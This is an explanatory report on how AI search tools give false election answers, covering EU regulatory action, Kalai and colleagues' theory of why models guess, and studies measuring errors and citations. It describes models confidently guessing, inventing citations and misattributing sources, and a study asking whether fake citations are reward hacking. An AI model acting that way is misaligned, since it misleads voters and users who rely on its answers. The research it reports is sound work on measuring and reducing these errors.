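# Hallucination, deepfakes and automated election influence in AI search and chat tools, and how they are measured

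## AI search tools and the three election risks regulators named

AI search tools answer questions with generated text instead of a list of links. The term covers chatbots that can search the web, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and the AI summaries that search engines place above their ordinary results. Voters can ask these tools who is standing, what a party proposes or how to vote by post. Many of these products can also generate images, speech or video.

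In 2024 the European Commission named three election risks of generative AI: false answers from AI tools, which it called "hallucinations"; deepfakes that go viral; and automated manipulation of online services that can mislead voters. These risks arise in different ways, so a method that measures one is of little use for the others.

### From question to answer

Every AI search tool is built on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model can answer many questions without looking anything up, but it then relies on patterns from its training, which ended well before the user asked the question. Those patterns don't include recent changes, such as a polling station that moved last week or a candidate who withdrew yesterday. AI search tools use web search to find this newer information.

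A voter who has moved house might ask an AI search tool whether she can still vote in the regional election. Depending on the product, the model, a fixed rule or the user pressing a button first determines whether the tool runs a search. If it does, the model usually turns her question into one or more queries. It may add the name of the region and the year, and replace "moved house" with "change of address electoral register". A search engine matches the queries against its index of the web and returns a ranked set of pages. Software then picks out the passages that seem most relevant and passes them to the language model. This step is usually called retrieval.

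The model then writes an answer using the question, any earlier messages in the conversation, the company's standing instructions and the retrieved passages. It generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time and adds links to some of the pages. Some tools repeat this process several times, searching again when the first pages don't fully answer the question. Companies may also add a filter that blocks answers on certain subjects, including elections, and replaces them with a refusal or a link to an official site.

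With ordinary search results, a voter chooses a page, sees who published it and reads the relevant line in context. An AI search tool selects pages and summarizes them for her in a finished paragraph. The links let her verify a statement only if she opens them and the pages support it. Two voters who type the same question may also get different answers, because the model generates text partly at random, page rankings shift and companies update their models. Measuring a tool's reliability therefore requires collecting many answers and recording when and under which settings the tool gave them.

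Products differ in how much of this process they use, and in a stand-alone chatbot searching is optional. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT has fully integrated web search but its chat interface does not necessarily use it, which is why the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". One voter may therefore get an answer that draws on today's official pages while another gets one based only on the model's training. This mixture also complicates the legal treatment of such tools. The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considered the decision defensible but said its consequences would depend on how the Commission applied it, because ChatGPT works differently from a classic search engine.

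AI summaries above search results reach people who have not chosen to use a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews is the best-known example. These summaries start from search results and are often not part of a conversation.

Some assistants also make pictures, speech or video, which works differently from answering questions. An image generator turns a written description into a picture without needing a web page, and there is no correct answer to check the picture against. Microsoft's search engine Bing offered both functions in 2024. "Copilot in Bing" answered questions, and "Image Creator by Designer" made images. This partly explains why Bing drew the Commission's attention over false answers and deepfakes at the same time.

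### How the Commission came to name the three risks together

The legal basis was the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". Providers of these services must assess risks including "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and must take reasonable measures against the risks they find. The Commission may ask them for information about their assessments and measures.

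The European Commission put draft guidelines on election risks out for consultation on 8 February 2024, ahead of the European Parliament elections in June. On 14 March it sent questions about generative AI to the platforms Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X, and to the search engines Bing and Google Search. It asked what the companies were doing about three risks: hallucinations, deepfakes that spread rapidly online and, in the wording quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*, "automated manipulation of services" that could mislead voters. The companies had until 5 April to answer the questions on elections and until 26 April to answer the rest, which included questions on illegal content, the protection of minors and intellectual property.

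The list of recipients helps explain the grouping. Six of the eight were platforms on which content spreads, while Bing and Google Search were places where people look for answers, and the Commission wrote that its questions concerned both the creation and the dissemination of AI content. The final text of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), published in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, makes the same division. For services that people can use to create misleading AI content, the Commission recommends making that content detectable, for instance with watermarks, testing the system on election subjects before release, and basing answers as far as possible on reliable sources such as electoral authorities. For services that can spread such content, the recommendations concern labels, moderation and advertising rules. The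 Commission therefore drew up the three risks as an administrative list to cover very different companies in a single round of letters, not as a theory of how AI misleads voters.

Microsoft's answers to the March questions did not satisfy the Commission, which on 17 May sent a legally binding request for internal documents and data that the company had not disclosed. In *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024), the European Commission said it acted because it suspected that Bing may have breached the DSA, and it repeated the three risks almost word for word. The Commission could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for missing the 27 May deadline or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A missed deadline could also bring periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover.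 These penalties concerned Microsoft's replies to the regulator, not the accuracy of what Copilot told voters.

As Kroet reported in *Microsoft urged to answer EU questions on Generative AI*, a Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company had been "fully cooperating" with the request, which was still voluntary at the time, and pointed to its tools for the 2024 elections. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had studied Bing's chatbot during state and national elections in 2023. In The Decoder's *EU threatens Microsoft with billion-dollar fine over generative AI misinformation in Bing*, the group's Clara Helming said that Copilot had named fake candidates, misrepresented poll results and invented scandals about politicians. She said the group had informed Microsoft but had seen no improvement.

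Little has publicly come of the inquiry. The European Commission's register of enforcement steps, *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, shows four requests for information under Bing in its version of 6 November 2026. Three date from January, March and May 2024, and the last, with no subject given, from 23 September 2025. The entry records no formal proceedings, preliminary finding, fine or closing decision. Five of the eight services that received the March questions have faced formal proceedings, some on grounds far removed from AI. The other three, YouTube, Google Search and Bing, have so far received only requests for information. In January 2026 the Commission also announced an investigation into Grok, X's chatbot.

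The Commission has neither established that Bing misled voters nor cleared it. A request for information obliges a company to answer the regulator, not the public, so outsiders still do not know how often Copilot erred or how many people asked it about the election.

The June 2024 election does not settle the matter either. According to Brussels Signal's *No evidence of major disinformation incidents during EU elections, Commission admits* (2024), the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, reported some increase in online misinformation before the vote. It added that the European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, "did not detect any major disinformation incident". This is reassuring about content that circulates in public, where fact-checkers can see it. But a chatbot's false answer normally appears only on one person's screen,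 so thousands of voters could receive one without anyone recording an incident.

The European Commission is revising its election guidelines. In *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act* (10 November 2026), it cited the rapid development of generative AI and increasingly sophisticated manipulation as reasons for the update, and asked for comments by 23 November. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) noted that the final text was still pending on 2 December.

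### Error, misuse and influence

The Commission's three labels need sharper definitions before anyone can count anything.

An answer is false if it contains at least one statement that is wrong, invented or out of date. Copilot's fake candidates are an example. The definition includes outdated statements because a voter who relies on the previous election's registration deadline still misses the vote. Most people would hesitate to call that deadline a hallucination, which the European Commission's guidelines describe as "incorrect, incoherent, or fabricated information". Under this definition, a single mistake among ten correct statements makes the whole answer false, and long answers have more room for mistakes than short ones.

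A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound or video that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. An example would be a recording, released two days before a vote, in which a candidate's cloned voice announces that she is withdrawing. The guidelines also apply the word to realistic fakes of objects, places and events, so an invented scene of ballot-stuffing with no recognisable person in it would count. The choice of definition affects statistics. After Spain's general election of November 2026, EU DisinfoLab reported a finding by the fact-checking alliance Comprobado that AI-generated videos had targeted candidates on all sides. Under the narrower definition, such a video is a deepfake only if it convincingly imitates a real person, so an AI-made cartoon mocking a candidate would not count.

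"Automated manipulation of services" is the vaguest of the Commission's terms, and the Commission did not define it in its request to Microsoft. The closest passage in the guidelines, on the "integrity of services", mentions inauthentic accounts, bot networks, fake engagement and coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Much of this falls under what researchers call an influence operation, a covert, coordinated effort to sway public opinion through accounts or sites that hide who runs them. For example, an agency might run 300 accounts that pose as local pensioners and have a language model write their posts. Automation makes this easier, but people can also run such accounts by hand. The Commission's phrase could also cover attempts to manipulate an AI search tool itself, for instance by publishing pages in the hope that the tool will retrieve them.

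The three risks can be divided more simply by whether anyone intends to deceive. The guidelines partly make this distinction, treating people who abuse generative AI to deceive voters separately from systems that produce false information without anyone intending it. Deepfakes and influence operations are misuse, because someone uses the tool to deceive. A false answer is usually an error, and it can reach a voter even when everyone involved is acting in good faith.

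The influence of a tool on its own user fits neither category. A chatbot might change a voter's mind by giving her only accurate facts, chosen to favour one party. This would involve no false answer, deepfake or covert network, so none of the Commission's three labels would cover it. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, wants AI-generated electoral guidance to become part of the DSA's risk framework. It tested ChatGPT and Gemini during Hungary's 2026 election and found their guidance frequently "unreliable" and "inconsistent", according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026).

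Each of these problems needs its own kind of measurement. To measure error, researchers ask a tool a fixed set of questions and compare its replies with verified answers. The result is a percentage that depends heavily on which questions they ask. In its guidelines, the European Commission recommends that companies monitor the factual accuracy of their tools' election answers, but it does not prescribe a method or an acceptable error rate.

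Researchers cannot calculate a similar percentage for misuse. They can ask a tool to produce a deepfake of a politician and record how often it does so, which measures the strength of the safeguards but not how many people try to get round them. They can also collect the deepfakes and fake accounts in circulation, but this counts only those that somebody has detected, so the total may leave out well-made operations.

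Measuring influence requires human subjects. The most reliable method is a randomised experiment, in which researchers randomly assign some people to talk to a chatbot about an election and then compare their opinions with those of people who did not. A tool's error rate is not a substitute, because even a tool that gets one answer in five wrong will mislead few voters if hardly anyone asks it about the election or believes its answers. Accurate answers may also change how people vote, and an error rate would not capture that.

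## How an AI search tool comes to give a false answer

A false answer can start in the language model, which may produce a plausible election deadline even when its training gave it no reliable one. It can also start in retrieval, such as when a search turns up the rules for the previous election. Research on language model errors relies mostly on trivia questions and mathematical theory, while the evidence on retrieval errors comes largely from testing the tools on election questions.

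### Why a language model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a much-discussed explanation. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

An AI search tool's false answers can start with pretraining, when its model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that the model can learn and apply to new sentences, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text mentions someone's birthday only once, perhaps in an obituary, the model has little basis for choosing the true date over the other 364, which fit the sentence equally well.

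Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks: writing statements, and sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can also do the sorting. If it gives a statement a probability above a set threshold, the statement counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Suppose the model has to sort a pile made up half of valid statements and half of random errors. The paper proves that

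error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. Their ratio is tiny for a question such as a birthday, which has hundreds of wrong answers. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their actual share of the training text, which ordinary pretraining tends to keep small. A model that would missort 10% of birthday statements should therefore get at least about 20% wrong when it writes them.

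A companion result is that, for facts without a pattern, the rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times. Both results assume that the training text has no errors, so the false statements do not come from copying mistakes. They apply to a model straight after pretraining, not to a finished chatbot.

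Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, name town meeting notes as another likely source of facts that appear only once. Local election information is often this rare. For example, the address of a precinct's polling place may appear in a single notice.

A model can get a birthday wrong because the date appeared too rarely in its training text, but rarity does not explain every error. References to books and articles usually appear in many places, yet models often invent them. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing information less reliably than databases. Their theory also explains little about facts that change. The theoretical paper *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this work builds, counts a statement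 as a fact simply if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. A deadline that a legislature has since repealed would still count as a fact, and hundreds of pages may still repeat it. A model can therefore get an election rule wrong because the old version appeared too often in its training text.

### Why further training leaves the guesses in place

After pretraining, companies train a model further to answer questions and follow instructions. They compare versions of the model on standard tests called benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know".

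If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher average score even when that chance is 1%, so a developer who selects models by such scores will tend to select the ones that guess.

A penalty for errors reverses this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). The same guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, so the model does better to abstain. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence, where 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. This kind of penalty is closer to a voter's real situation, since a wrong deadline can keep her from voting, while "I don't know,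 ask the county" only means she has to make a phone call.

Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. The researchers also show that ranking models by accuracy can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

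The *Nature* version adds an experiment with four models from 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With this check, GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, so it would have looked worse on an ordinary leaderboard. Its average score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28, which implies that its wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. When the researchers included the scoring rule in the question, the check improved all four models' scores under every rule. Without the check, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than if they had never answered.

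Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a tool to be. Their argument about scoring shows that guessing raises a model's score, but not that the scoring caused models to guess.

### Replies and later experiments

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) examined why models invent references to court cases and scientific papers. Naboulsi put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from successive stages of training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% in the pretrained versions to 56.7% in those with further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones. However, the rise was not steepest where the incentive to invent was greatest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. The models could have produced the same figures simply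 by complying with requests for sources. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because a proof would require changing the reward during training.

Other researchers have changed the rewards used in training and found that they affect how often a model guesses, but the right setting is hard to find. In the experiments of *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers improved accuracy but eliminated abstention and led to many false answers, much as expected from the scoring argument. With a fixed reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the model began abstaining too much early in training and did not recover. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) had more success with a moderate reward for "I don't know", which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance,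 particularly in larger models.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains why models working without search have trouble abstaining only when they are wrong. To do so, a model must be able to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, and knowing its average error rate is not enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. In a simulation where right and wrong answers were separated about as well as published methods typically manage, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At the top of the range the paper cites from the literature, the loss was still about 28%.

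OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) takes the opposite view in its title but accepts that "I don't know" would prevent many supposedly inevitable errors. If Yona and colleagues are right, however, a tool that avoided errors this way would also withhold a great deal of correct information, which few companies will want.

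Kalai and colleagues recommend that models express doubt instead, as in "I think it is five days, but check with the county". This helps only if the doubt reflects how unsure the model is about that particular answer. If every answer carries a warning, voters can't tell which ones are doubtful. Expressing doubt also fails where a model is consistently wrong. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) criticizes Kalai and colleagues on similar grounds, arguing that better-judged confidence does not correct a model's wrong picture of the world. It predicts that retrieval will help most where an answer depends on individual outside facts. Most questions about voting procedure are of this kind.

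### Where retrieval goes wrong

Kalai and colleagues expect search to reduce false answers but not end them, because ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing clear. Search also introduces new errors. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put voters' questions about ten US states to six models for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation. They asked each question in English and Spanish, so each drew twelve answers. In one question, an imagined Arizona voter asks what happens if the signature on her mail ballot doesn't match and how long she has to fix it. A search tool can make a mistake at several steps in answering her. Outsiders normally see only the answer and its links, so they often have to infer which step failed.

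The model may not search at all. Web search was available throughout the ISD study, but some answers carried no citations, and de la Fuente and colleagues think it likely that the model had not looked anything up for these. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. Among all answers, 71% in English and 55% in Spanish were complete. This gap does not isolate the effect of searching, because models may skip the search more often on certain kinds of question, and a missing citation does not prove that no search took place. Yona and colleagues suggest that a model might skip a necessary search because it lacks a reliable signal of its own uncertainty, and so has no good basis for choosing when to search.

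If the model does search, it may find an old page. Arizona voters used to have five business days after an election with a federal office on the ballot to correct a mismatched signature. A temporary law changed this to five calendar days for the elections of 2024 to 2026. Seven of the twelve answers to the Arizona question were outdated or wrong, and every model except Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the business-day deadline. Election Day was 3 November 2026, so the correct deadline was Sunday 8 November, but under the old rule it would have been Tuesday 10 November. A voter who trusted the chatbot could have tried to correct the signature two days late, and the county would not have counted the ballot.

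De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that all the models lacked current information that was easy to find, because none did well on Arizona and their scores were close together. They do not trace the wrong deadline to particular pages, so some models may have reproduced it from training. Other states show the same pattern. Every model wrongly stated in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot because the date on the envelope was missing or incorrect, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Minnesota had allowed any adult US citizen to witness an absentee ballot since 2024, but models often still said the witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. The rule changed two years before the test, so a model's age alone is unlikely to explain the mistake.

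The search query can contribute to a false answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers. If a model puts the wrong year in its query, the search engine is more likely to return that year's rules, even if no one has planted a false page.

An AI search tool can give a false answer even when it draws on a reliable page. The clearest examples date from 2023 and come from AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections*, which studied Bing's chatbot, then named Bing Chat, in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland. When the chatbot took poll figures from a single source, its numbers often differed from those on the linked page, and sometimes it ranked the parties in a different order. It also claimed that the Freie Wähler party had lost support after antisemitism allegations against its leader, Hubert Aiwanger, when the party had risen in the polls.

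Combining pages creates further errors. Bing Chat sometimes treated figures from several polls as comparable, although pollsters' results normally vary. In Switzerland, it made errors in matching candidates with their parties and cantons. Translation can also blur distinctions. In the 2026 study, some Spanish answers confused voting locations with county election offices, which could send a voter to a building where she cannot vote.

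Election law has many exceptions, and a short answer tends to leave them out. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits from an identification document on their ballot. If a voter leaves the digits out in 2026, officials can check her signature instead and still count her vote. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked models about this rule directly, ten of twelve answers explained the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine mentioned the signature check. The models could evidently find the exception, but they mostly left it out unless they were asked about the rule directly.

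Depending on its wording, an answer with such an omission may be true but incomplete ("Utah asks for four digits") or false ("Utah will reject your ballot without them"). The ISD study counted an answer as inaccurate if it presented a conditional outcome as automatic. Models made several errors of this sort about Ohio. When asked whether someone who had missed the deadline for changing her address could still vote, they often named the wrong polling place and overstated the consequences of casting a provisional ballot (one that officials check before counting) at the wrong location. De la Fuente and colleagues call this "false certainty" and want models to flag rules that are conditional or have recently changed.

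A tool can also give an unsupported citation, which is a link to a page that does not contain the claim credited to it. Bing Chat attributed wrong poll figures to news outlets that had reported the right ones, and it sometimes cited real sources for invented scandals about candidates. The link makes the answer look checked, and a voter who doesn't open it may blame the news outlet if she later discovers the error.

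### The dispute over "hallucination"

Many researchers and companies call all of these errors hallucinations. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics wrote "factual error" instead. They object that a hallucination is a temporary false perception, and a language model has no perceptions. They add that its errors are frequent and have structural causes. They also found OpenAI's use of the term inconsistent, because the company first defined it as "making up facts" and later as content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources.

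Their other, practical complaint is that the word lumps together nonsensical errors, which readers can spot, and misleading ones, which they may miss. In 2023, for example, Bing Chat often named Volker Bouffier as the lead candidate of the conservative CDU party in Hesse, a name that would look right to many voters, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. In AlgorithmWatch's press release for the study, Riccardo Angius of AI Forensics urged people to "discredit" the term. AlgorithmWatch kept to its choice of wording in a later audit, *In the run-up to the German federal state elections*, which sorts such answers under "inaccurate" and describes them as containing factual errors.

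Other critics share this objection but don't propose the same remedy. United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* calls the metaphor misleading because it presents a technical flaw as a human condition. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* prefers "bullshitting" because a chatbot produces convincing text without regard to truth. That may describe the mechanism well, but it doesn't help anyone count errors, since the term by this definition covers correct answers too.

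The campaign group Democracy Reporting International first described chatbots' wrong election answers as "misinformation", meaning falsehood without intent. In *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, it switched to "disinformation" because, in its view, a company that learns of the errors and fails to act knowingly accepts their spread. The change reflects a judgement about the company's responsibility, not a new explanation of what causes the errors.

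Researchers who use the term "hallucination" disagree about its meaning. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods, while Yona and colleagues restrict it to errors stated without suitable qualification. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that only 35% of recent papers on the subject defined it as confident errors, and that many detection methods mostly detected expressed uncertainty rather than confident errors. Some researchers use "confabulation" for a narrower group of errors, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary answers that can change each time someone repeats the question.

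The choice affects which errors a measurement catches. The three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai are a clear example of confabulation, and a program that compares repeated answers would have flagged them. Arizona's old signature deadline is probably not confabulation, because models from five different companies gave the same wrong rule. Asking again would most likely have produced the same answer, so comparing the answers would not have revealed the error. Someone has to check the answer against current Arizona law to catch it.

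## Measuring errors and unsupported citations in everyday use

Checking a chatbot's answer against one state's election law is slow, and most questions people ask AI search tools have nothing to do with voting. Researchers have developed several ways to score answers on any subject. Some methods count whole answers and others count single claims or links, and the choice greatly affects the error rate.

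### Scoring an answer

The simplest method uses short factual questions with one known answer, such as the year someone won a prize. Graders mark each reply as right, wrong or not attempted. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used to compare OpenAI's models, works this way. If a tool gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30, its accuracy is 50% on all questions but 71% on those it attempted.

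AI search tools usually write several sentences, so graders can also split an answer into single claims and check each one. For example, "Apply by 20 April and send a copy of your ID" contains two claims, and one may be wrong while the other is right. Graders can research whether each claim is true, or only check whether the pages that the tool cites support it. The second check is quicker, but it doesn't establish whether the claim is true.

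A third method scores how well a tool's links support what it says. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their links, and citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they are attached to. A tool that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. Under the paper's standard, every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be news to another.

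Suppose a voter asks how to vote by post in Northport, an invented town, and the tool replies with five sentences and six links.

| Sentence in the answer | Linked pages | Sentence fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Any registered voter can vote by post. | Page A contains this rule. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Apply by 20 April and send a copy of your ID. | Page A gives only the date, page B only the ID rule. | Yes, by A and B together | 2 of 2 |
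| 3. The council posts ballots two weeks before election day. | Page C is about parking. | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4. You can post the ballot back or hand it in at the town hall. | Page A gives both options, page D only the first. | Yes, by A alone | 1 of 2 |
| 5. The council does not count late ballots. | None | No | No links |

Three of the five sentences have full support, so citation recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six links count, so citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. A link that supports only part of a sentence counts if the sentence's links together cover all of it and no single link does so alone. Both links in sentence 2 meet this condition, but page D in sentence 4 does not, because page A alone supports the whole sentence. Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into one score, their harmonic mean, which here is 2 × 0.60 × 0.67 / (0.60 + 0.67), or about 63%.

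Counting claims gives a different figure, 71%. Sentences 2 and 4 each contain two claims, which makes seven in all, and the links support five of them.

None of these scores measures whether the answer is true. If page A dates from the previous election, the deadline in sentence 2 may be wrong, but recall and precision stay the same. Sentence 5 may be correct, but it lowers recall because it has no link.

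### Whether the links support the text

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four early AI search tools, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, in February and March 2023. Their 34 human graders found that links fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of links supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that seemed more helpful often had less accurate citations. The researchers suspect this is because some tools copied closely from the pages they cited, since copied text usually matches its source but may not address the question.

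In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested a narrower skill, identifying the source of a news excerpt. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), researchers took excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each excerpt to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 requests in total. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

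The tools gave incorrect answers to more than 60% of the requests, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid tools Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 identified more articles correctly than their free counterparts, but gave more wrong answers because they declined less often. Of Grok 3's 200 answers, 154 contained a link that led to an error page.

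The Tow researchers acknowledge that people may not normally use chatbots this way. They also ran each request only once. Some publishers had blocked some of the tools from reading their sites, and in those cases the best possible response was to say that the tool could not answer. Only OpenAI and Microsoft replied, and neither addressed the findings. OpenAI said it had worked with partners to improve the accuracy of its citations, and Microsoft said it respected publishers' instructions to keep their pages out of its AI models.

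The largest recent test of whether cited sources support AI answers examined Google's AI Overviews. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI start-up Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions through Google in late 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the summaries, and again in early 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Oumi used the language model GPT-5 to check whether each summary contained the right answer, and a model of its own to check whether the cited passages supported each claim.

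According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of summaries with the right answer rose from 85% in the first round to 91% in the second. Among correct summaries, the share not fully supported by their links also rose, from 37% to 56%. In the second round, 39% of all summaries were both correct and fully supported, and the cited passages supported 67% of individual claims.

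These figures may overstate the problem. Oumi compared each claim only with the passages that Google's links highlighted, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. The company also sells tools for building models like the one it used as a judge, and it checked that model by hand on a small sample, which included 25 accurate summaries. On the other hand, a source can fully support a claim that is false, and Facebook was the second most frequently cited source.

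Google said the study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported. A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. This addresses the complaint about wrong official answers but not the one about unrealistic questions, because the questions in Google's version are drawn from SimpleQA.

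### Errors in answers about the news

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants with questions that people had really asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions, in 14 languages, included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied similar standards to sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

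Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Some factual errors were simple. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. The gap came from sourcing. Excluding misquotations, Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors of the four, in 94 of 675 answers (14%), while ChatGPT had the most, in 135 of 678 (20%).

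The wording of the test may have made Gemini's sourcing worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few users would type. Gemini often responded by crediting the broadcaster without linking to it. Graders found incorrect or unverifiable credits of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

The results also depended on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The broadcasters did not pick questions for their difficulty, but they had an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism.

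The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, and the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's sample fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. This suggests that the assistants improved, but the comparison is rough. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first used mostly paid ones, and it was less likely to include fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. The EBU's members wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. No second international round seems to have followed, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% figure in July 2026.

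Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives more recent results for tools that search the web. Over two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day reports from six regional BBC services and put each question to six chatbots. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. Across all six chatbots, including the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini, about 12% of answers were wrong.

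Multiple choice makes the task easier. Each question in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the source of these results, had five options, so random guessing would get a fifth of them right. When the researchers had the chatbots answer without options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. When they added a false detail to the question, accuracy fell much further, to between 19% and 70% for the four models they tested this way.

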